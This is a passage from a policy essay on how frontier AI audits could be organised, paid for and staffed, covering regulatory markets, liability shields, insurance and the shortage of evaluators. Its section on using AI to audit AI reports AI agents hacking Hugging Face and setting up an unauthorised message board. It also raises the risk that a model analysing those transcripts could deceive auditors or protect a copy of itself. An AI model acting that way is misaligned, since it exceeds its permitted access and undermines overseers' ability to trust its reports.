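2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
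3. Choose the kind of auditor that best fits both answers.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues would leave most governance and security audits, and standard benchmarks that need only black-box access, to private firms under public oversight. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon may uncover a working method, which is a good reason to limit who sees the results. Public testers might also be able to keep up, because only a few companies build advanced models.

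They estimate that this would take hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. They scaled the staffing of existing regimes to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. Scaling from aviation's 1,800 staff gives 600 to 900, from the 1,200 for medical devices gives 100 to 200, and from the 40 for computer security at nuclear plants gives 1,250 to 2,000. They call these figures rough and accept that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

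Counting the tests gives another estimate of the staff needed. Stein and colleagues assume that up to a dozen auditors may be needed to gather evidence on a single threat. If six developers each released four models a year, and a team of 12 spent a month testing each model for each of five threats, the work would take 120 people full time. More staff would have to design the tests, judge the results and supervise private auditors, so an estimate in the hundreds looks reasonable.

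The study describes how these regimes divide the work but does not measure how well they perform. A public body may have the legal authority to check something but lack the staff or information to do it. Aviation had one of the highest levels of public involvement, yet the FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the 737 MAX's certification and missed the danger in its software.

A public regulator can also have conflicting goals. In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They found that giving regulators a secondary duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit. They also concluded that voluntary and industry-led schemes are no substitute for a public regulator with real enforcement powers.

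### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to set the goals of AI regulation and private regulators to choose the methods. They argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while an industry that writes its own rules doesn't answer to voters. Both had ties to the AI industry, Clark as a co-founder of Anthropic and Hadfield as an adviser to OpenAI.

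Suppose a government wants to limit the number of accidents self-driving cars have per million miles. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this, and requires every car company to hire one. One regulator might analyse data from the cars to spot risky driving, while another might inspect how each company tests its software. The companies choose a regulator based on cost and convenience. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients, and can suspend a regulator's licence if its clients' cars crash too often.

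Hadfield and Clark think supervising private regulators would be easier for a government than regulating companies directly, because it might have to oversee 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They also expect competition to attract investment in better ways of checking AI, which they doubt the public sector would develop.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a lenient regulator may win clients for a while but will lose all of them if it loses its licence. Hadfield compares the idea with FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. The SEC could hardly close FINRA, because it has no competitors. If there were several licensed regulators, the government could close one and its clients could move to another.

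This reply is convincing only if the government can tell when a regulator is failing. It can count car accidents, but some of the worst risks from AI have no such measure. Hadfield suggests requiring that a model give a terrorist no more help in developing a biological weapon than existing tools do. The government can't wait for attacks to find out whether a regulator's clients meet that standard. It would have to judge the regulator's test methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

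Private regulators of frontier AI would also have few potential clients. If six developers were divided equally among three regulators, a regulator would lose half its income when one client left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail in such a small market. They also warn that governments may neglect to oversee the regulators, as happened with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. No government body formally oversaw the agencies' ratings, and the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors. Regulatory markets look more promising for hiring tools or bank software, where there are many clients and regulators can measure more of the results.

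Hadfield separately proposes a way to make it easier to stop a dangerous model. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, and businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties. If officials suspended a model's registration, its commercial customers would have to stop using it. The government could then halt sales quickly without first winning a case against the developer.

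### Certification in return for legal protection

Regulatory markets force developers to pay for oversight, whereas the independent verification model rewards them for accepting it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed expert organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain trust and "legal clarity". Fathom sponsored SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations, and at the time hoped to become a verifier itself.

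Supporters have disagreed about how much legal protection to offer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed protecting certified developers from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write a computer virus, for instance, the victims could not sue the developer. Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action* proposed broader protection. A developer that passed yearly audits would be safe from all tort claims in the state, meaning lawsuits for compensation by people it had injured. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A patient harmed by a medical chatbot could therefore not sue over the developer's ordinary carelessness.

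The original version of SB 813 would have offered even stronger protection by making certification a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

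In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to weaken the protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. Legislators later removed the presumption, so under the final law an audit counts only as evidence. According to CalMatters' copy of the law, a verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

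The best argument for legal protection is that a voluntary scheme must give companies a reason to join. A developer can't easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable care for a technology this new, but with a certificate it would know in advance. Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill also argued that independent experts could update safety standards as AI changed, which traditional agencies find hard.

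The main objection is that protected companies have less reason to prevent harm. Suppose a certified product is likely to cause $10 million of harm a year, and a $1 million repair would halve it. A company that had to compensate its victims would make the repair, because it would save $5 million in compensation. A fully protected company would save nothing and might not look for the fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Consumer lawyers pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a respected standard, so a good certificate would help it in court without the protection.

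The objection is strong enough to rule out full immunity. A presumption of reasonable care is easier to defend, since victims could still win by showing that the developer was careless. But even the original offer did not win the industry's support. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, partly because they thought companies would have too little say in the certifiers' work.

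In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for the opposite approach, in which frontier developers would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way. Developers would then have a reason to pay for any audit that prevented more harm than it cost, provided they could afford to compensate the victims.

### How insurance could create demand for audits

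Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an AI failure that costs $100 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. An audit finds some of the faults and cuts the chance to 0.6%, so the expected loss falls to $600,000:

(1% − 0.6%) × $100 million = $400,000

An insurer that covered the whole loss would gain from any audit costing less than $400,000. It could require an audit or offer a lower premium to companies that had one. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even a basic audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, so only the cheapest would be worth buying in this case.

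Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage expects insurers to be one source of demand for audits. Insurers could require audits from AI developers and from large companies that depend on AI. Investors and business customers might ask for them too.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own safety auditors. Unlike an auditor that the developer pays, an insurer that relies on a lenient report will have to pay for the resulting accidents.

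The incentive weakens when a loss is larger than the company's assets. If the company in the example has only $20 million, it can lose no more than that before going bankrupt, and its victims would bear the other $80 million. The same audit then saves the company just 0.4% of $20 million, or $80,000, so it has no financial reason to buy one. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 million would solve this, because the premium would reflect the whole loss. But if the policy paid out no more than $10 million, the audit would save the insurer only $40,000. For an engineered pandemic, no insurer could offer enough cover.

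### Why insurers are cautious

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past claims, but they have few such records for AI. Suppose audits cut a company's yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need about 7,800 company-years of records from audited companies and as many from unaudited ones. With 100 companies in each group, that would take 78 years, and the AI systems would have changed many times by then. Insurers can learn about less serious failures sooner because they happen more often.

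Fathom's *The Missing Layer* reports that insurers lack the shared standards and independent evaluations they use for other risks, which makes cover for AI either unavailable or very expensive. The problem is partly circular, because insurers want evidence from audits before they offer cover, but companies have less reason to pay for audits until insurers reward them for doing so.

AI may also cause losses at many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 failures a year, or $1 billion in claims. If all the companies use the same general-purpose model, a flaw that affects them all in the same year could lead to $100 billion in claims. Auditing each company separately might not reveal the shared flaw.

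In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business liability policies. An insurer that uses such a clause no longer needs to check whether its customer's chatbot is safe. The customer must then bear the risk or buy separate cover, for which an audit might help it get a better price.

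AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents, and is trying to build a market for that insurance. Kahn reports that it has also donated to Brundage's new institute, AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier AI. With enough claims data from certified agents, AIUC could learn which requirements of its AIUC-1 standard prevent losses and revise the others. It has a reason to certify strictly if it pays a good share of the claims itself, but if other insurers pay most of them, it could profit from certifying as many agents as possible.

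Even a strict insurer will focus on harm that leads to claims. If an AI agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never find out, and so never sue. The insurer then loses nothing and has no reason to pay for a test that would reveal the mistake. A legal duty to test is more useful than insurance for this kind of harm.

### Governments as customers

A government can also require audits as a condition of buying AI, without regulating the whole market. A vendor that pays for an audit to win a public contract can then show the results to its private customers. The Pentagon already sets computer security requirements for its contractors, and Stein and colleagues included these among the regimes they studied.

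California legislators tried something similar for AI in 2024. SB 892 would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted a purchasing standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying parts of the bill would delay critical projects and make them more expensive. The state could reduce these delays and expenses by starting with new contracts for the riskiest systems, while agencies kept buying the rest as before.

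That would also suit some buyers. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told Fathom that hiring outside auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. A public hospital buying a tool that drafts medicine lists could choose the auditor itself and make the vendor pay. The vendor would then have less influence over the auditor than if it had done the hiring.

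Purchasing rules have little effect on companies that don't need public customers. A vendor that fails a public hospital's audit can still sell the same tool to private clinics, which may never hear about the result unless the contract requires the hospital or the vendor to publish it.

### Will reputation keep new auditors honest?

Most of these designs rely on private checkers, and one hope is that they will be careful to protect their reputations. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher doubts that this will work for new firms. An established accounting or law firm has a valuable name to lose, although that did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. A new AI audit firm without such a name can profit from overly positive certificates, and if it is caught, its owners can close it and start another.

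Customers may also struggle to tell good auditors from bad ones. Dave Garland, who invests in technology for the property industry, complained to Fathom about firms that sell a badge after watching a carefully limited demonstration. The public may assume the badge covers the whole product.

Langenbucher opposes making auditors liable whenever a system they certified causes harm, because experts still disagree about what terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean. Auditors could face lawsuits over questions they were never hired to examine, and might protect themselves with excessive and expensive checks. Langenbucher would instead have auditors disclose their general methods and publish a short certificate or score for each client. Auditors would also need accreditation and have to follow independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies.

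Disclosure would let experts criticise a weak method, but it wouldn't reveal an auditor who described a good method and then didn't follow it. Catching such an auditor takes re-checks like those in Gujarat. Legislators could also make auditors liable only for fraud or gross negligence, which would avoid most of the lawsuits Langenbucher fears. A small audit firm might go bankrupt before paying its victims, so it would need insurance too.

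## Are there enough people to do the work?

Few people can currently examine AI, whichever institution is in charge of checking it. Bramwell (2026) complains in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state's new law calls for a profession that does not exist.

The complaint that there are too few people to do the work covers three separate shortages. People who can evaluate frontier models are scarce because the skills are new and AI developers want to hire the same people. Auditors who understand a sector such as medicine are scarce mainly because there are so many systems to check. Governments need only a handful of officials who can judge an audit report, but they can't match private-sector pay.

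### Evaluators of frontier models

METR, probably the best-known private evaluator, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Companies, government bodies and religious groups had asked it for help. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed and wanted to be many times larger, but could not find the people despite offering up to $503,000 a year.

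That is one employer's account, and a very selective employer will always find candidates scarce, but others describe the same problem. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier audits, thinks the field can overcome the shortage, but only with a concerted effort.

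In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Those six are about a sixth of the 35 people METR employed in August. Placing six people at each of six developers would take 36, which is more than METR's entire August staff.

Some government teams are larger. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the EU's AI Office had more than 125 people, though many of them were lawyers and policy specialists. Both have their own work to do, and neither can be hired as an auditor.

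Demand for this work is growing quickly. The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire an auditor by the end of December. *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

### An estimate for Massachusetts

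The Massachusetts proposal would require a compliance audit every year and an evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Suppose that an audit takes eight people three months and an evaluation takes six people two months. For one developer, the yearly work is

(8 × 3) + 3 × (6 × 2) = 60 person-months, or 5 person-years

and for six developers it is 30 person-years. These inputs are guesses, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

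| Assumption | Person-years per developer | Person-years for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5 | 30 |
| AI tools halve the work of each evaluation | 3.5 | 21 |
| The audit takes six months instead of three | 7 | 42 |
| Each evaluation needs 12 people instead of six | 8 | 48 |
| Each of three kinds of risk needs its own evaluation | 11 | 66 |
| A six-month audit, with a 12-person evaluation for each of three kinds of risk | 22 | 132 |

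The number of separate evaluations matters most. The Senate's text calls for one per category of catastrophic risk, so 66 may be more accurate than 30, unless one team can cover several categories at once.

Audit teams could also be larger. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't cover (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That standard seems too strict for a compliance audit, where much of the work is comparing records, but it fits an evaluation of how a company trained a model.

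All these figures assume that people spend the whole year on audits. If they spend a quarter of it on training, hiring and developing new tests, the starting estimate rises from 30 to 40.

Each evaluation may also take more work. METR measures models partly by how long a skilled person would need to do the hardest tasks the models can complete. In its original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a test built around eight-hour tasks would need 64-hour tasks a year later, and paying people to attempt each task for comparison would cost eight times as much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder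 to measure".

A federal law could increase the work or reduce it. Irwin reports that audits under the FRONTIER Act would assess whether the largest developers follow their own standards and whether their practices are good enough, which takes evaluators as well as compliance auditors. But Illinois could reduce the work by accepting the federal audit in place of its own.

### Why developers can outbid auditors

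METR pays fairly well, and describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. A copy of its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers $250,000 to $450,000 a year, and more for exceptional people. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to the organisation, gives a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a job investigating computer intrusions.

Developers can outpay nonprofits because they can offer shares on top of salary. If both offer a researcher $400,000 a year and the developer adds shares worth $600,000 a year, a nonprofit audit organisation would have to pay $1 million to match the total. Five such researchers would cost $5 million a year, which is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and far less for the biggest companies. A law that made developers pay for proper audits could therefore support competitive salaries.

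Higher pay would not produce many more evaluators in the first year or two. It would mostly move existing evaluators between employers, probably away from universities and state agencies. Over a longer period it would increase their number, because more students would choose the work.

Small organisations are also short of staff for jobs other than research. According to Ottenheimer, METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen an API key, which gives access to an AI service, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. An organisation that holds developers' secrets needs security staff as well as evaluators, and AI companies compete to hire both.

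### How independence rules shrink the pool

Much of the relevant experience comes from working at the companies that need auditing. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions that rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. If a developer follows these conditions, former employees who own shares in it have to sell them before auditing it.

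How many people a conflict-of-interest rule excludes depends on its wording. Suppose there are 120 qualified evaluators outside the AI developers, and 60 of them recently left one of six developers, ten from each. If the rule bars people only from auditing their former employer, 110 can still audit any one of the six. If it bars anyone who recently worked for any developer, only 60 can. The broader rule addresses the risk that a former OpenAI employee might be biased against Anthropic or hope to work there next, but it excludes half the evaluators.

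The field's existing rules are looser than either. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. The omission of pending job offers is the hardest to defend, because a rule against them would exclude very few people at any one time.

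The evaluators are also connected to one another. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that METR's former chief operating officer, who now sits on its board, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The chief executive of a third member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman traces much of the field's money to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI. Shared backgrounds and funders make it harder to find an unconnected team to repeat some of an evaluator's work, though they don't prove that anyone has slanted a report.

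SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. If so, legislators who copied those rules could exclude one of the few organisations with enough experience. They could instead exclude only the individuals with close ties and let their colleagues do the work, which is easier at a firm of 500 people than at one of 35.

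### Auditors for hospitals, banks and employers

Regulated sectors need many more people, but the skills are more common. The United States has more than 5,000 hospitals. If each wanted an outside check of ten AI tools a year, and each check took two person-weeks, the work would take 100,000 person-weeks, or about 2,200 people working 46 weeks a year. Checking only the two riskiest tools at each hospital would take about 430 people.

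Pharmacists, medical statisticians and bank model validators already know much of what this work requires, and AI developers are not trying to hire most of them. A pharmacist could learn to draw a random sample and record errors properly far faster than a programmer could learn pharmacy. But these people have other jobs, and a pharmacist who spends a month auditing is away from the ward. Europe's notified bodies, many of which already have a backlog of medical devices, will also want similar people for work under the AI Act.

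Hospitals would ease this shortage by sharing one team's examination of a vendor's records, since each would then have only a short local test to run. Raising pay at METR would not help.

### Officials who can judge a report

Under the Massachusetts proposal, six developers would produce six audit reports and at least 18 evaluations a year. If two officials spent three weeks on each document, the work would take 144 person-weeks, or about three people working full-time. Those three would have to notice when an evaluator had used an easy test or left out a dangerous version of a model. Gujarat's pollution board did not question gaps in its audit reports.

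A state that pays ordinary public salaries will find it hard to recruit someone who could earn $450,000 at METR. Irwin notes that lack of capacity is a particular problem for states, which have smaller budgets. Illinois and Massachusetts could employ a joint team. They could also give less specialised staff a list of questions to put to auditors, as state bank supervisors have done for their examiners. A list would help staff catch predictable omissions, but not a new way of gaming a test.

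### The defence department's assessors

The US defence department has spent years building a private workforce of this kind for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The programme covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, and many of them need a certificate from an outside assessor. Irwin mentions the programme as a precedent for AI auditing.

To become an assessor, a candidate must pass an exam for a basic professional certificate, then have at least three years of cybersecurity experience and pass another exam. Leading a team requires more experience. The assessor's firm must pass a security assessment by government staff. People may not assess a company that they helped prepare for assessment within the previous three years.

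The scheme is running about three years late. In 2020 the department planned to put the requirement in all relevant contracts from October 2025. It redesigned the scheme in 2021, partly to reduce the burden on contractors, and the requirement first appeared in contracts in November 2025. Under the schedule set that year, it would apply in full only from November 2028.

The department estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. When the requirement took effect, fewer than 100 firms were authorised to do one. A certificate lasts three years, so 100 firms would have to complete about 25,500 assessments a year, or roughly five each per week.

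The department used several methods to narrow the gap. It phased in the requirement over three years, let about 65% of the affected companies assess themselves, and kept the most demanding assessments for government staff. From 2022 its own assessors also worked alongside private firms on voluntary assessments, which could later count as certificates. This gave new firms supervised practice before companies depended on them. An AI regulator could copy all of these methods.

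The cybersecurity precedent fits compliance audits best. Assessors check most contractors against a published list of 110 requirements, which a training course can teach. Nobody has an equivalent list for deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous. The delays are also a warning to legislators, because firms have little reason to hire and train assessors while the rules and dates keep changing.

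### Making a small workforce go further

Staggered deadlines are the cheapest remedy. Under the starting assumptions for Massachusetts, if all six developers needed an audit and an evaluation at the same time, the work would occupy 84 people, many of whom would have little to do for the rest of the year. If the deadlines were spread evenly, about 30 people could do it all. A regulator could also begin with the two or three largest developers and add the others a year later. This would leave some models unexamined in the meantime, but a rushed evaluation of all six might miss more.

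Governments could do some of the work until private auditors are ready. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they are writing a federal bill with such a transition. A national government is better placed to do this than a state, and the British institute shows that a public body can recruit technical staff. But a temporary arrangement could weaken both sides if the government recruits evaluators from the private organisations that are meant to take over.

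Secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period, can transfer skills faster than a course. Developers' engineers know the most about frontier models, but an engineer who will return to OpenAI in six months should not be judging OpenAI. Universities, accounting firms and bank supervisors could lend people with fewer conflicts of interest. Regulators could also lend out their own staff, since an official who spends three months with an evaluation team will understand its reports better.

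Organisations can also share specialists. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so none of the three has to employ every kind of expert. One team of biologists could serve several developers, although a mistake in its method would affect every audit it worked on.

Training helps more slowly. Suppose a newcomer needs 18 months of supervised work, and each experienced evaluator can supervise two newcomers by giving up 40% of their time. Thirty evaluators could train 60 people, but would meanwhile do the work of only 18. Anyone who started in January 2027 would finish in mid-2028, six months after the Illinois requirement begins. The field would therefore have to complete fewer evaluations in 2027 to have enough evaluators later. This is worth doing, but organisations that depend on current contracts will be reluctant to do it without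 outside funding.

### Using AI to audit AI

AI can save the most time on reading. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board they had set up without permission. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's small team handed much of the analysis to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 in credits on it.

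The team could hardly have read every transcript themselves. If each held a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one and 65,000 hours for them all. That is about 35 years of full-time work for one person, or a year for METR's entire staff.

But the team could not be sure that its AI was telling the truth about the other agents. According to Ottenheimer, the analysis was done by an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, OpenAI had donated the credits, and METR acknowledged in its report that it was not protected against the model deceiving it. A model might protect a copy of itself or share the blind spots that caused the behaviour, and either fault would leave the same gap in the report.

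Auditors can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, although the company under audit may refuse to send its confidential files to a rival. A model with downloadable weights, running on the company's premises, avoids that problem but may be less capable. Auditors can also hide known examples of misconduct among the files and count how many the AI finds.

Checking the AI's work by hand is hard. Suppose an auditor picks 60 transcripts at random from those the AI has cleared, reads them in full and finds no misconduct. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the cleared transcripts could still contain misconduct, and the reading would take 3,000 hours. Reading excerpts would be faster but could miss misconduct that is apparent only over a long stretch.

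Firms may also fail to do the checking. Germer's opinion article *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (2026) cites large firms' recent failures to control AI hallucinations, or invented facts, as a warning about AI in auditing. In 2025, for example, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained made-up references. A hurried reviewer could easily have missed them, and a claim about what an agent did in a million-token transcript is harder to check than a reference.

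For now, AI seems less useful for deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. AI may therefore save a lot of time for people who sort evidence but do little to relieve the shortage of experienced evaluators, whose main contribution is thinking of new tests.

### Is access the tighter limit?

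Some critics think the main problem is that developers decide what evaluators can see and say, rather than the number of evaluators. Gyges considers METR understaffed, but also argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, which more staff would not change.

The Hugging Face investigation supports this view. According to Ottenheimer, OpenAI gave METR only 285 transcripts for its first two visits, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and provided the full set on the third. OpenAI also withheld the main model involved. Twice as many investigators could have read the 285 transcripts faster, but METR would still have lacked the other thousand or so until the third visit.

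Developers can also restrict publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the report was redacted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers progress faster. That may be a good reason, but other experts still can't check the conclusions.

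Evaluators who depend on goodwill for access may also censor themselves. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the state's law on registering AI auditors, said evaluators had told her they were careful because "we want them to let us back in". This is second-hand evidence, but any evaluator without a legal right of access would have the same incentive.

Yet Barnes, who runs the organisation most affected, says talent is the main limit. Chiodo's experience helps to reconcile the two views. He says auditors get nothing done with a million documents and need access to people above all. Each interview takes an evaluator's time as well as an engineer's, so wider access is of little use to a team too small to follow it up. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

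Where assessments are voluntary, access seems to be a tighter limit than staffing, because it restricts what existing evaluators can establish. Staffing could quickly become the tighter limit once a law guarantees access. From 2028, Illinois will entitle auditors to all the material reasonably necessary for their work, and six developers could then open their records in the same month. Evaluators need time to gain experience, so recruitment and training have to start before the guarantee takes effect.
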